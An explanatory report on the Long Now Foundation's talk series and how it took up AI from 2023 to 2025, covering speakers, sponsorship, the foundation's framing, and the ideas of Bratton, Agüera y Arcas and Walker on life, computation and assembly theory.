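# Long Now Talks and AI after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025

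## What are Long Now Talks, and when did they turn to AI?

The Long Now Foundation is a non-profit organization in San Francisco that promotes long-term thinking. Stewart Brand, Danny Hillis, Brian Eno and others founded it in 1996. Brand had created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a directory of tools and books that became a handbook of the American counterculture. Hillis is a computer scientist who started Thinking Machines in the 1980s, a company that built highly parallel computers with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Eno, a musician and artist, coined the phrase "long now", which the Long Now Foundation (2024) defines as "the next and last 10,000 years". That covers roughly the age of farming and cities so far and an equal period ahead.

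Hillis proposed the foundation's best-known project, a mechanical clock meant to keep time for 10,000 years. A first prototype began running at the end of 1999 and went to the Science Museum in London. The site for the full-size clock is a mountain in West Texas. The foundation also writes years with five digits, so 2023 becomes 02023. The extra zero is partly a joke about software that will fail in the year 10,000 and partly meant to make the present date look early.

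The idea the foundation uses most often to discuss change is Brand's pace layers model, which he set out in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999). The model divides a civilization into six layers that change at different speeds. From fastest to slowest, they are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Brand adapted the model from a description of buildings, in which the furniture moves every few weeks while the frame stands for generations. Experiments happen in the fast layers, and most of the results disappear. The slow layers absorb the few that last and constrain the fast layers. In this view, a society gets into trouble when one layer forces another to change at the wrong speed, as when commerce clears a forest faster than it can regrow.

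Brand launched the lecture series in 2003 as Seminars About Long-term Thinking. Eno gave the first lecture, "The Long Now", that November. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Talks* page, more than 400 speakers have followed. A typical evening lasts about an hour and features one speaker, or two in conversation, before a live audience in San Francisco. A host often asks questions at the end. Some talks take place at The Interval, the foundation's bar, café and museum, and others in theatres around the city, including the Herbst, the Cowell, the Brava and Club Fugazi. About once a year, the foundation's members give "Ignite" talks of exactly five minutes each.

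Most of the audience watches or listens remotely. The Long Now Foundation streams the talks live and releases them as videos and podcasts, free to everyone, with support from over 12,000 members in 65 countries. In 2024 the foundation put its reach at over 19 million people, but that figure includes readers of its essays, so it doesn't measure how many people heard any one talk.

### The change of name

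The name "Seminars About Long-term Thinking" gradually changed to "Long Now Talks". The new name was in use by April 2023, when Fort Mason Center's *Long Now Talk* (2023) announced a conversation between the science fiction writers Becky Chambers and Annalee Newitz on April 18. The Long Now Foundation's web page for its May 2024 members' evening used both names, mentioning "Long Now Talks" in one paragraph and asking for sponsors for "Seminars About Long-term Thinking" further down.

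The podcast was slower to change its name. Podcast Addict, a podcast directory, still listed it as the Long Now Foundation's *Seminars About Long-term Thinking* when the newest episode was from 10 December 2024. Castbox, another directory, listed the feed as "Long Now" by the time its latest episodes included one from 28 May 2025. The name therefore probably changed in the first half of 2025, give or take some weeks, since directories can lag behind the feeds they copy. The audio files are still in a folder labelled "salt", the initials of the old title.

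The Long Now Foundation also had a second series, *Conversations at The Interval*, which had run since 2014 with its own podcast. The Fort Mason Center notice for Chambers and Newitz has "Long Now Talk" in the heading and "A Conversation At The Interval" in the text, and the foundation now lists that evening among the main lectures. The new name may have served to bring the two series together.

### AI in the series before ChatGPT

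The Long Now Foundation had hosted talks on AI long before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its *Seminar List View*, a record of the main series from 2003 to 2024, lists three early lectures on the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people drive technological change too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. The novelist Bruce Sterling gave "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole" in June 2004. The inventor Ray Kurzweil spoke in September 2005 on "Kurzweil's Law", the claim that technological progress accelerates. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had done most to popularize the idea of the singularity, took up the opposite case in February 2007 with "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

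Four more talks came between 2019 and 2021. John Brockman presented *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays on AI, and Ian McEwan presented *Machines Like Me*, a novel about an android. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell spoke on "Responsible & Secure AI", and Kate Darling, a researcher on robots and society, compared the future of robots with the history of domestic animals.

That makes seven titles out of some 265 up to the end of 2022, or about one every three years. The figure is rough because a lecture on another subject can dwell on AI, and the list leaves out most of the evenings at The Interval. At that rate, two years without a lecture on AI would not be unusual. Such a gap is more surprising in 2023 and 2024, when much of the public was using AI for the first time and many of the companies building it were near the theatres.

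### 2023 and 2024

The Long Now Foundation's site index has 13 talk pages for 2023, 7 for 2024 and 11 for 2025. The foundation's listed titles for 2023 cover psychedelics, biotechnology for wildlife, Jenny Odell's search for a life beyond the clock, sharing property, climate fiction and very old trees. None of the full-length lectures has AI in its title.

The Long Now Foundation's *Ignite Talks 02023* (2023) lists 13 members who spoke at Club Fugazi on 11 July 2023, including Dave Elfving with "My AI Co-Teacher". Andra Keay's "Robotopia", given the same evening, was at least on a related subject. The foundation published no text of either talk. The first talk about AI in the series after ChatGPT seems to have been Elfving's five-minute talk about teaching, given by a member rather than an invited speaker.

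Four of the longer evenings in 2023 had subjects close enough to AI that the speakers might well have discussed it. The most likely was the applied mathematician Coco Krumme's talk at The Interval on 12 September. *The False Promise of Optimization* (Krumme, 2023) traced how optimization went from a mathematical technique to a principle for running the modern world, and argued that streamlined systems are less resilient and more prone to failure. Machine learning uses this technique, since training a neural network means adjusting a vast number of settings until a measure of error is as small as possible. However, the abstract discusses "optimized models" in general and does not mention AI.

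Two weeks later the political scientist Henry Farrell spoke on the end of the American bet on globalization. *The Complex Aftermath of Globalization* (Farrell, 2023) dealt with problems that arise from the linked choices of many governments and people. Its abstract lists climate change, inequality, food security, supply chains, weak democracies and mass migration, but not AI, which the American government was by then treating as a matter of strategy. The historian Abby Smith Rumsey followed on 10 October with *Hijacked Histories, Polarized Futures* (Rumsey, 2023), which drew on twentieth-century Russia to explain how authoritarians fight over a nation's past. The abstract does not mention synthetic text and images, though they would have been an obvious modern extension of the subject.

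*Resisting Dystopia* (Chambers and Newitz, 2023) differs slightly because both speakers write fiction with robots in it. They discussed how to imagine futures that people might want to live in, and Newitz called such writing "Topian", neither utopian nor dystopian. In the foundation's summary, the closest thing to a mention of AI is a passing remark that dystopian stories can expose the unexamined risks of "totalizing technological or ideological worldviews".

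The foundation offers a recording and a short description of each of the four evenings, but no transcript. The descriptions are good evidence of what the foundation thought each lecture was about, but they don't reliably show what came up during an hour on stage. Someone in those audiences probably asked about ChatGPT.

The foundation held fewer talks in 2024. Its old podcast description mentioned a lecture recorded each month, but it held none between the end of May and the middle of October. The writer Denise Hearn opened the year in January with a talk on the stories behind economic policy. Jonathan Cordero, who directs the Association of Ramaytush Ohlone, spoke on indigenous knowledge in February, and in March the artists Alicia Escott and Heidi Quante worked with their audience to invent words for new feelings about the climate. The novelist Neal Stephenson spoke in the autumn on the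 dawn of the atomic age, followed by Roman Krznaric and Kate Raworth on economics and history. The only other full-length event was *Lost Landscapes*, Rick Prelinger's regular programme of archival film. The Long Now Foundation's *Ignite Talks 02024* (2024) adds eleven talks by members, on subjects from the programming of living cells to a solar clock, and none of their titles mentions AI. No description in the Long Now Foundation's podcast feed mentions AI either, from the Chambers and Newitz evening of April 2023 to the Krznaric and Raworth evening of November 2024.

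### 2025 and after

On 29 January 2025, about twenty-six months after the release of ChatGPT, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton gave "A Philosophy of Planetary Computation". Judging by titles and descriptions, it was the first full-length lecture of the period with AI at its centre. The podcast version came out on 20 March. Four more lectures centred on AI followed before the end of the year, the last of them Kate Crawford's *Mapping Empires* (2025), on the history of power behind today's AI systems.

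| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Subject | AI central? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Benjamin Bratton, philosopher | Computation and intelligence on a planetary scale | Yes |
| 14 February | Ahmed Best, actor and teacher | Imagining the future through feeling and play | No |
| 25 February | K Allado-McDowell, artist | Art and media made with neural networks | Yes |
| 19 March | Kim Stanley Robinson, novelist, and Stephen Heintz, foundation president | A new logic for international relations | No |
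| 27 March | Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, journalists | Why American government builds too little | No |
| 1 April | Sara Imari Walker, physicist | What life is and how to measure it | No |
| 22 April | Kim Carson, formerly of IBM | Purpose and creativity with AI | Yes |
| Podcast 9 October | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google researcher | Intelligence in living things and machines | Yes |
| Podcast 5 November | Lynn Rothschild, NASA biologist | Biology as a source of engineering ideas | No |
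| 12 November | Kate Crawford, AI scholar | Technology and empire since 1500 | Yes |
| No date given | Rick Prelinger, archivist | Archival film | No |

Two of the evenings marked "No" were about politics at a time when AI was a political issue. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the Robinson and Heintz evening mentions AI once, alongside biotechnology and geoengineering, as a rapidly changing field with "ambiguous prospects". Klein and Thompson called for faster building and more public money for science, and the summary of their evening does not mention AI. Walker's lecture is more closely related to the AI talks than its description suggests, because Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also treat intelligence as something that grew out of life.

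By this count, AI was central to five of the eleven talks in 2025 and to none of the full-length talks in the two years before. A stricter count would leave out the talks by Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, whose titles concern computation and intelligence in general, for a total of three. Including every talk whose description mentions AI would add the one by Robinson and Heintz, for a total of six. The pages are also uneven units, since an Ignite evening with 13 speakers has one page and so does a lecture by one person. The main result holds despite these differences. Even the strict count gives 2025 three AI lectures, as many as the series had held on the singularity in its first four years. The speakers at the five talks were a philosopher, an artist, a former IBM manager, a Google researcher and a critic of the industry, so the foundation was not simply repeating one successful booking.

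Long Now Talks continued to cover AI in 2026. The foundation had nine talk pages for that year by May. In "Civilizational Optioneering", Indy Johar argued that a society facing shocks it cannot predict should keep as many futures open as it can, and that AI's effect on work and value means people must ask again what it means to be human. Agüera y Arcas returned to appear with the writer and broadcaster Baratunde Thurston at the Cowell Theater. The foundation advertised their event as a case for cooperation over dominance among human, animal and artificial minds.

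## How did the foundation fit AI into long-term thinking?

The first lectures on AI followed soon after the Long Now Foundation changed its leadership. In a joint letter, the foundation announced Rebecca Lendl as executive director and Patrick Dowd as president of the board. The letter is undated, but Lendl and Dowd probably published it in the last weeks of 2024. They wrote of a redesign of The Interval "this year", which points to 2024, and invited members to a happy hour on Monday 3 February.

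Lendl had been interim director since early 2023. Her predecessor, Alexander Rose, left the post after more than 26 years of service to focus on the clock and on research into long-lived organizations, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Honoring Alexander Rose*. Lendl had earlier been the first chief operating officer of the Center for Humane Technology, the group behind *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary critical of social media, according to the foundation's *Rebecca Lendl*. Dowd was a longtime member who had headed brand innovation at PayPal and then advised on the relaunch of the talks. As president, he continued to help choose the speakers, and he interviewed Benjamin Bratton and K Allado-McDowell on stage.

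Lendl was due to leave in early September 2026, and the board was still looking for a successor when the Long Now Foundation announced her departure. Mick Costigan now chairs the board. According to the foundation's *Mick Costigan*, he leads a team at the software company Salesforce that studies the future, with AI among its main subjects, and spent a year as a fellow in AI policy at the World Economic Forum.

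### Dowd's three frames

Dowd made the case for the new programme in his essay *Reframing the Future*. He begins with three simultaneous changes: the rapid rise of AI, the worsening ecological crisis, and new ways of creating and preserving knowledge. He argues that all three give people reason to think differently about their place in time. The foundation already has tools for this, which he calls frames, such as the extra zero in the year, the clock and pace layers. Frames also affect how people feel. When people look at the world in centuries rather than election cycles, he writes, their anxiety about the present starts to give way to a sense of possibility.

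Dowd then looks beyond California, where he says success usually means growth, while for the foundation "success is measured in time, not scale". His first new frame is the Majority World, a term the photographer and activist Shahidul Alam coined for the countries often called "developing". It raises the question of whose futures people imagine and whose knowledge they preserve. Dowd argues that parts of the Majority World have long recognized that human knowledge is only one part of the intelligence around us. This leads to Interspecies Ecologies, where he considers puzzle-solving ravens, octopuses and forests linked by fungi. He thinks that growing knowledge of living minds, the collapse of ecosystems and the arrival of AI together require us to reconsider what intelligence, consciousness and time are.

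The last of the set is Neural Media, Allado-McDowell's term for media built on networks of neurons or on mathematical models of them, as generative AI is. Dowd argues that these media appear to think, reason and create, whereas earlier media broadcast or connected. He therefore calls the foundation's role "clear" and says it must help develop "frameworks for using these powerful new tools responsibly" in the service of long-term thinking.

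That last step is the weakest, because Dowd gives no example of such a framework and does not say who would use it or what irresponsible use would look like. The rest of his argument supports the more modest conclusion that AI bears on old questions about intelligence and so deserves a place in the lectures. Dowd also promises calm but ends with an urgent warning about accelerating technology and ecological tipping points. There is some tension between the two, since people close to a tipping point have some reason to be anxious.

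In practice the foundation used the frames loosely. A list of recent essays on its website has four under Neural Media, three under Interspecies Ecologies and only one under Majority World, by Stephen Heintz, the president of an American foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. Bratton's essay is under an older heading, The Big Here, and Sara Imari Walker's essay on life and computation is under Interspecies Ecologies.

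Three of the Neural Media essays are about what remains for people to do. Taras Grescoe's "The Codes AI Can't Crack" argues that AI is revolutionizing the study of ancient history but human ingenuity is still essential. Such claims about AI's limits can date quickly. Dowd's "The Inheritance of Dreams" is about dreaming freely in the age of AI. Kim Carson's "Inspired by Intelligence" argues that the real revolution is in how people redefine their purpose. In a talk of the same name, she described AI as a mirror, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Inspired by Intelligence* (2025). These essays focus more on humans than *Reframing the Future*, in which Dowd urges readers to look beyond human perspectives.

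### The foundation as a counterweight

Lendl's podcast introductions include a short appeal for members, in which she calls the foundation "a counterweight" that deepens people's capacity "to move wisely in these times of uncertainty". She made the appeal before Allado-McDowell's talk, in the transcript published with the Long Now Foundation's *On Neural Media* (2025), and again in October 2025 before Blaise Agüera y Arcas's talk, in a listener's transcript, Baltakatei's *What is Intelligence?* (2025). The wording would suit a talk on any subject. It echoes Brand's original aim of getting civilization out of its "pathologically short attention span", so the foundation is a counterweight to short-term thinking in general rather than to AI.

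Lendl came closer to taking a position on AI when she introduced individual speakers. Before Bratton's lecture, she said that technologies are "outpacing our capacities" and offered the evening as a chance to do "a little catching up" (transcript in Long Now Foundation, *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, 2025). Before Agüera y Arcas's, she praised him for getting past the questions of whether AI is good or bad and whether it will take over, into "much more fruitful territory". Many AI safety researchers would object, because they consider a takeover an open and urgent question.

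Four of the foundation's five talk pages on AI have sections headed "Why This Talk Matters Now" and "The Long View". The Long Now Foundation's *What is Intelligence?* (2025) explains in the first section that debates about the nature of intelligence seemed academic a few years ago, and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made them current issues. Its second section recalls a 1989 essay on intelligence by Danny Hillis and an early book by Kevin Kelly, a board member. "The Long View" covers the first photographs of Earth from space on Bratton's page, Fred Turner's history of twentieth-century media on Allado-McDowell's, and mostly earlier lectures about technology and landscape on Kate Crawford's. All four of these sections are mainly about the past. The foundation shows that AI belongs to a conversation its members have been having for decades, but the sections contain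 very little about AI over the next 10,000 years.

### What pace layers imply for AI

Brand's pace layers model is the obvious way to connect AI, which changes within months, to a mission measured in millennia. The foundation had a good opportunity to do this in 2024, when it launched *Pace Layers*, an annual journal with a section for each of the six layers and a new essay on the model by Brand. The foundation's summary of the first issue covers all six layers without mentioning AI. Dowd discusses both AI and pace layers but does not apply one to the other. The layers and the warning about forcing one of them to change at the wrong speed come from the foundation, but applying them to AI is this report's inference.

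AI spans several layers. A new model belongs to commerce, while the images people make with it come and go with fashion. The data centres and power lines it runs on are infrastructure. Laws on AI belong to governance, and ideas about how people should learn or what counts as authorship belong to culture. The minerals and energy it uses come from nature.

These parts move at very different speeds. According to Baltakatei's transcript of his talk, Agüera y Arcas said that models used to grow by a factor of about 1.25 a year and now grow by a factor of 3.72, which makes them about 50 times larger after three years. The foundation publishes its newsletter four times a year and its journal once. In January 2025, Bratton referred on stage to the previous week's news about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and podcast listeners heard the remark seven weeks later.

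An organization working at that pace cannot usefully comment on every new model, and by Brand's account it doesn't need to, because most of what happens in the fast layers disappears. It can do more in governance and culture, by helping people decide which uses of AI to keep and by noticing when a fast layer damages a slow one. In the Long Now Foundation's transcript, Allado-McDowell gave the example of companies setting aside their sustainability goals because of AI's energy needs, after the market had turned a fairly conservative field into an "arms race". In Brand's terms, commerce was putting pressure on nature. Dowd's "frameworks" might then be rules and habits that protect the slow layers, though he does not say so.

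This reasoning assumes that the slow layers have time to absorb what the fast ones produce, which is a serious weakness. If AI could do irreversible harm within a few years, waiting to see which experiments lasted would mean acting too late. In the Long Now Foundation's transcript, Bratton argued instead that people should update their culture to match what scientists already know. Lendl's remark about catching up suggests something similar. Both would speed up a slow layer, which has its own dangers in Brand's model.

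### Who paid and who spoke

At the end of the podcasts with Bratton and Allado-McDowell, Lendl thanked Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as "our lead sponsor for this year's Long Now Talks". She thanked it in the same words in the October podcast, so the sponsorship covered the whole 2025 series, not only the lectures on AI. The credits don't include the amount or terms. In its account of Lendl's tenure, the Long Now Foundation credits her with finding "new lead funding partners" but does not name them.

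The supporters named on the Long Now Foundation's talks page in August 2026 included the board, the John Templeton Foundation, the Jackson Square Partners Foundation and several individual donors, but not Anthropic. The sponsorship may have ended at the end of 2025, but the list is weak evidence for that, because the foundation's older website also omits Anthropic from its long list of sponsors for *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, even though Lendl thanked the company in the podcast of that talk.

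The sponsor and AI both arrived in 2025, but the sponsor may not have brought AI into the programme. Dowd was already working on themes such as neural media when he was an adviser, and neither his essay nor the credits show whether the foundation chose its speakers before or after it found the money.

Several speakers have connections to Antikythera, a programme on the philosophy of computation that Bratton directs at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank.

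| Speaker | Tie to a technology company | Tie to Antikythera |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Bratton | Visiting researcher in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence group | Director |
| K Allado-McDowell | Started Google's Artists + Machine Intelligence programme; led or co-led it for eight years | None stated |
| Kim Carson | Formerly at IBM, where she helped lead Watson Education | None stated |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Vice president at Google; founder of Paradigms of Intelligence | Author in its book series |
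| Kate Crawford | Senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research | None stated |

All five had worked for or with a large technology company, three of them with Google. Bratton was a visitor in the group Agüera y Arcas had founded, and Agüera y Arcas's book appeared in a series from Bratton's programme, Antikythera. The lecture of 16 September 2025 was also the book's launch, according to the introduction to Bratton and Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?*, a published version of their conversation that evening. Bratton was the guest host and thanked the foundation on Antikythera's behalf. When he raised the common worry about AI's energy and water use, he asked Agüera y Arcas to "correct our thinking on this", though a host without a stake in the book might have pressed harder.

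The circle looks narrow on this evidence, and its lead sponsor came from the same industry. But the foundation also invited critics of that industry to speak. Allado-McDowell complained of the arms race, and Crawford came to discuss the hidden costs of AI. Kelly, who hosted her evening, asked what responsible, non-extractive AI might look like, according to the Long Now Foundation's podcast description. Bratton criticized much of the thinking behind alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers, users or humanity intend. Anthropic treats alignment as central to its work, so a sponsor seeking flattery would probably not have chosen that lecture. The critics were insiders too, since Crawford works for Microsoft and Allado-McDowell spent years at Google. None of this shows that Anthropic influenced the choice of speakers or what they said.

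Audiences heard Bratton's objections to alignment but no full lecture from a person who works on it. The Long Now Foundation's list of speakers from late 2022 to autumn 2025 includes no recognizable member of an AI company's alignment team or an AI safety institute, and Crawford, who spoke in November, came from neither. The list does not name the members who gave Ignite talks, so one of them could be an exception. The case that AI could destroy humanity came up in September as a joke. Bratton observed that Agüera y Arcas's book was coming out at about the same time as one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and he and Agüera y Arcas proposed a "cage match". The series held no such debate in 2025.

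## Is AI a continuation of life?

Bratton and Agüera y Arcas both see AI as a new stage in the history of life and expect the earlier stages to survive it, which is partly why they could joke about a cage match over human extinction. Sara Imari Walker, an astrobiologist and theoretical physicist at Arizona State University, also traces technology back to chemistry, but she denies that life is a kind of computation. Living things made AI, but it is harder to say whether AI works by the same process that produced them, and what would follow if it did.

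### Bratton's scaffolds

Bratton's first proposition on 29 January 2025 was that people discovered computation as much as they invented it. He supported this with two historical examples. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from about 200 BC that is often called the first computer, showed its users where they stood in relation to the stars. The earliest writing, Sumerian cuneiform, consisted mostly of receipts. These examples show that calculation is old, but not that anything computed before people did. Bratton relied on his later account of evolution to support that claim.

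Bratton borrowed the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem's distinction between instrumental technologies, such as bulldozers, which matter for what they do, and existential technologies, such as telescopes, which change how people understand the universe. People build an existential technology using their current model of the world, then learn from it that the model was wrong. Bratton puts computation in both groups. His best example of its existential role is climate change, which scientists could perceive only with satellites, ocean sensors, ice cores and, above all, supercomputer simulations. He expects AI to similarly show people that human intelligence is not what they thought it was.

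Bratton's evolutionary argument is about scaffolding, in which people build each technology out of earlier ones and it then becomes part of something more complex. In the Long Now Foundation's transcript, he extends this to life. A living thing uses its surroundings to reproduce itself, and does so better if it can also make external things that capture energy and information. Making such things well takes intelligence, because the maker has to imagine possible futures. Symbolic language makes intelligence work better by letting individuals share abstract ideas. Language in turn makes it useful to build intelligence artificially, and AI then changes language and the other layers beneath it. Bratton asked the audience to treat all this as a "napkin sketch".

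It deserves that label because each step has the form "to get really good at this, you need that". This explains why an ability would help a species that had it, but not why any species would acquire it. Bacteria have thrived for billions of years without language. The sequence seems to have a direction because Bratton traced it backwards from the one lineage that built computers.

Bratton's conclusion is more modest than his sketch, and this objection doesn't refute it. He sees no reason why the evolution of intelligence should peak with one species of primate, and calls this "the happiest news possible". But it doesn't follow that AI is the next layer, or that humans will benefit from it, since builders take scaffolding down once the building can stand by itself. Bratton said that advanced machine intelligence does not imply human extinction, but his sketch doesn't rule it out. He also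 raised the possibility that complex intelligence helps a species in the short term but destroys the conditions for its own survival in the long term.

### Life as computation

Agüera y Arcas drew a more definite link between life and computers. According to the foundation's page for *What is Intelligence?*, his book opens with the claim that "everything alive is a computer". He means that reproduction and evolution are computational processes, which DNA, RNA and proteins carry out. He doesn't mean that living things are digital computers.

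The claim depends on functionalism, the view that something is a kidney, a computer or a mind because of what it does, whatever it is made of. In his essay for the foundation, Agüera y Arcas (2025) traces this idea to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a universal machine that could carry out any computation, given the right instructions. Engineers can make such a machine from silicon chips, cogs or even chemicals in a test tube and get the same results. Bodies also have functions in this sense. A kidney cut in half doesn't work, whereas half a rock is still a rock, and an artificial kidney that filtered the blood would do the job just as well. If intelligence is a function too, then a machine that reliably does what intelligent beings do is intelligent. On stage, he argued that the people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" around 2000 would have accepted today's leading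 models as examples of it.

The philosopher John Searle objected to this kind of argument by pointing out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. In his essay, Agüera y Arcas answers that such objections assume something mysterious at the core of experience. This dismisses Searle a little too quickly, because Searle asks whether a model of a process is the process itself, and that question doesn't assume anything mysterious. A better functionalist answer is that some simulations really do what they simulate, as when a simulated calculator adds. Intelligence seems more like addition than like a storm, at least if people judge it by answers and actions. The comparison is much less clear for consciousness.

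Agüera y Arcas's other main source is the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. In the talk's version, a robot made of Lego paddles around on a pond of loose Lego. To reproduce, it needs a tape of instructions, a constructor that reads the tape and assembles the parts, and a device for copying the tape. The tape must include instructions for building the constructor and the copier. Biologists later found all three in cells: DNA is the tape, ribosomes are the constructors and the enzyme DNA polymerase does the copying. Von Neumann also showed that a constructor able to build anything its tape describes is a universal Turing machine made of the same material it works on. Agüera y Arcas summed up the result as "No computation, no life", according to the transcript of *What is Intelligence?*.

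This claim is stronger than von Neumann's design supports. The design shows one way a machine can reproduce, and real cells closely resemble it, but it doesn't rule out simpler ways. In one of the programming languages Agüera y Arcas's own team tried, a single byte can copy itself without a constructor or a separate tape. Organisms that inherit changes and grow more complex may still need something closer to von Neumann's design.

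### The soup of random programs

That research tested whether self-copying could start by itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs ran in an extended version of Brainfuck, a language people find very hard to write because it has so few commands. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and control loops.

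In each round, or epoch, the computer takes programs in random pairs, joins each pair end to end, runs the 128 bytes as a single program and splits the result back into two. Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner as it runs. The researchers set no goal and did not reward copying. To see when copying became common, they compared the randomness of the individual bytes with how far the whole soup would compress, since thousands of copies of one program compress very well, unlike noise, which hardly compresses.

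In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first copier appeared at about epoch 2,355, but zeros then spread through the soup before a new family of copiers took over. To check whether copiers were there from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found only three takeovers. A hand-written copier placed in the soup took over in 22% of runs of that length, so perhaps one or two random soups in a hundred contained a copier at the start. When the researchers switched off random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, about half of the runs still ended in a takeover, so programs rewriting one another were enough to produce copiers.

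On stage, Agüera y Arcas drew the "tentative conclusion" that almost any universe with randomness and computation will evolve life. *Computational Life* contains a counterexample, SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can in principle compute anything. The shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Neither version produced a copier from random programs, even after billions of executions, though a copier the team planted often spread quickly. The team suspects that the length of the simplest copier matters a great deal. Computation may therefore make self-copying possible in a universe without making it likely.

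### Do mergers explain it?

Agüera y Arcas was puzzled that complicated programs appeared so fast, even without mutation. His explanation was symbiogenesis, the merging of separate organisms into a new one. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued in 1967 that mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, were once free-living bacteria. Biologists came to accept this, but few accepted her larger claim that such mergers drive evolution. Agüera y Arcas thinks the soup supports that larger claim. Single bytes copy themselves first, then combine into short strings, which combine into longer ones. Each merger also adds information about how the parts fit together, which would explain why life tends to become more complex.

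*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper he co-wrote, weakens this part of the case. Its detector tests each program directly, so it could find the first self-copying program well before any takeover. The paper compared a soup of interacting programs with programs made by drawing bytes at random.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
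| Interacting programs in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, every value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

Interaction is better at producing copiers than blind chance, but not as good as chance with a suitable mix of bytes. The comparison slightly favours chance, because the researchers chose the last two mixes knowing what a copier needs. For example, the value 64 helps a program line up its copy with the start of its partner. They also tested mergers directly, by cancelling any interaction that joined strings beyond a set level of complexity. Copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup.

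In this system, then, mergers help copiers spread, but the first copier can arise without them. Knierim and colleagues still think recombination is powerful in biology, but they no longer consider their soup a good model of it. Mitochondria remain good evidence for symbiogenesis in cells, but the soup is now poor evidence that mergers are the general source of complexity, which is the claim Agüera y Arcas's forecast for AI depends on.

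Bratton asked whether the merging of human and machine intelligence would be a ninth major transition in evolution, after the eight that the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith listed in 1995. Agüera y Arcas said yes, and his test was "how big a deal it is on a planetary scale". AI may well pass that test, but a development can be that important without being a merger. By his own definition, symbiogenesis joins two things that already reproduce themselves, whereas AI models depend on people to build and copy them. In this respect they are more like his example of the cochlear implant, which cannot reproduce by itself but becomes more common because a larger living system keeps making it.

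### Walker's measure of life

Walker began by asking how complex a molecule must be before only life could have made it, a question she could test in a laboratory. She and the chemist Lee Cronin answer it with assembly theory. Its central quantity is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts when parts already made can be reused.

The word ABRACADABRA shows how the index works. Starting from single letters, three joins make AB, then ABR, then ABRA. Three more add C, A and D to make ABRACAD. The seventh join attaches another ABRA, which can be reused because it already exists. Without reuse, the eleven letters would take ten joins. The index therefore depends on structure as well as length. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (Bieniawski, 2026) gives the example of 01010101, which takes three joins, and 00011101, which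 takes six, although both have four zeros and four ones.

For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. Walker's second quantity is copy number, the number of identical examples that exist. One complicated molecule might form by chance, but many identical ones suggest that something keeps making them. According to the Long Now Foundation's *An Informational Theory of Life* (2025), the page for her talk of 1 April, no known process except life repeatedly produces objects with an index above 15. That figure is for molecules and doesn't transfer to words or programs. It also depends on which non-living processes chemists have examined, and one good counterexample would change it.

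Critics argue that the index restates an existing idea. Researchers led by Hector Zenil got the same results with ordinary statistical and compression algorithms, according to King's College London's *King's researchers challenge validity of Assembly Theory of Everything hypothesis*. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) equates the index with the Lempel–Ziv (LZ) family of methods, which shorten a file by replacing repeated sequences with references to earlier copies. It concludes that a single number is unlikely to define life or measure selection without accounting for the environment.

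Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, including Walker and Cronin, replied in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (2025) that the index differs mathematically from standard measures of entropy and compression, and that chemists can measure it physically. The critics had already complained that the theory's defenders misread them. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) says the critics never expected the index to be an ideal compressor. They had objected that nobody had shown that it works better than other measures or that nature favours it.

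Later mathematics partly supports both sides. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) proves that, for strings, the index equals the size of the smallest set of joining rules that generates the string. Finding that set is a well-known problem in data compression, so the critics were right to connect the index with that field. But the problem belongs to grammar-based compression, which builds a file from nested rules, not the LZ family the critics named. It is also much harder than the problem an ordinary compression program solves, so Walker's side was right that the two are different. In practice, compression can still give estimates close to the index. Bieniawski ran eight compression algorithms on 408 strings. On the most complex binary strings, the best overestimated the index by about 4% on average and the worst by about 20%.

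None of this settles whether the index detects life, since that depends on chemistry. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) argues that the index differs from algorithmic complexity mainly because it counts joins that are physically possible for a given kind of object. That is a reasonable defence of the index as a measurement. But if the critics' methods separate living from non-living chemistry equally well, the index is one useful test among several and would give little support to the larger claims in *The Physics of Causation* (2026). That paper treats causation and possibility as physically real and gives objects positions in an "assembly space", much as they have positions in space and time.

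### Where Walker and Agüera y Arcas disagree

The two agree that complex things come from joining simpler things that already exist, and that this gives evolution a direction. When Bratton asked in September whether his account "rhymes" with assembly theory, Agüera y Arcas said it did, and gave the example of a spear, which nobody could make before there were stone points.

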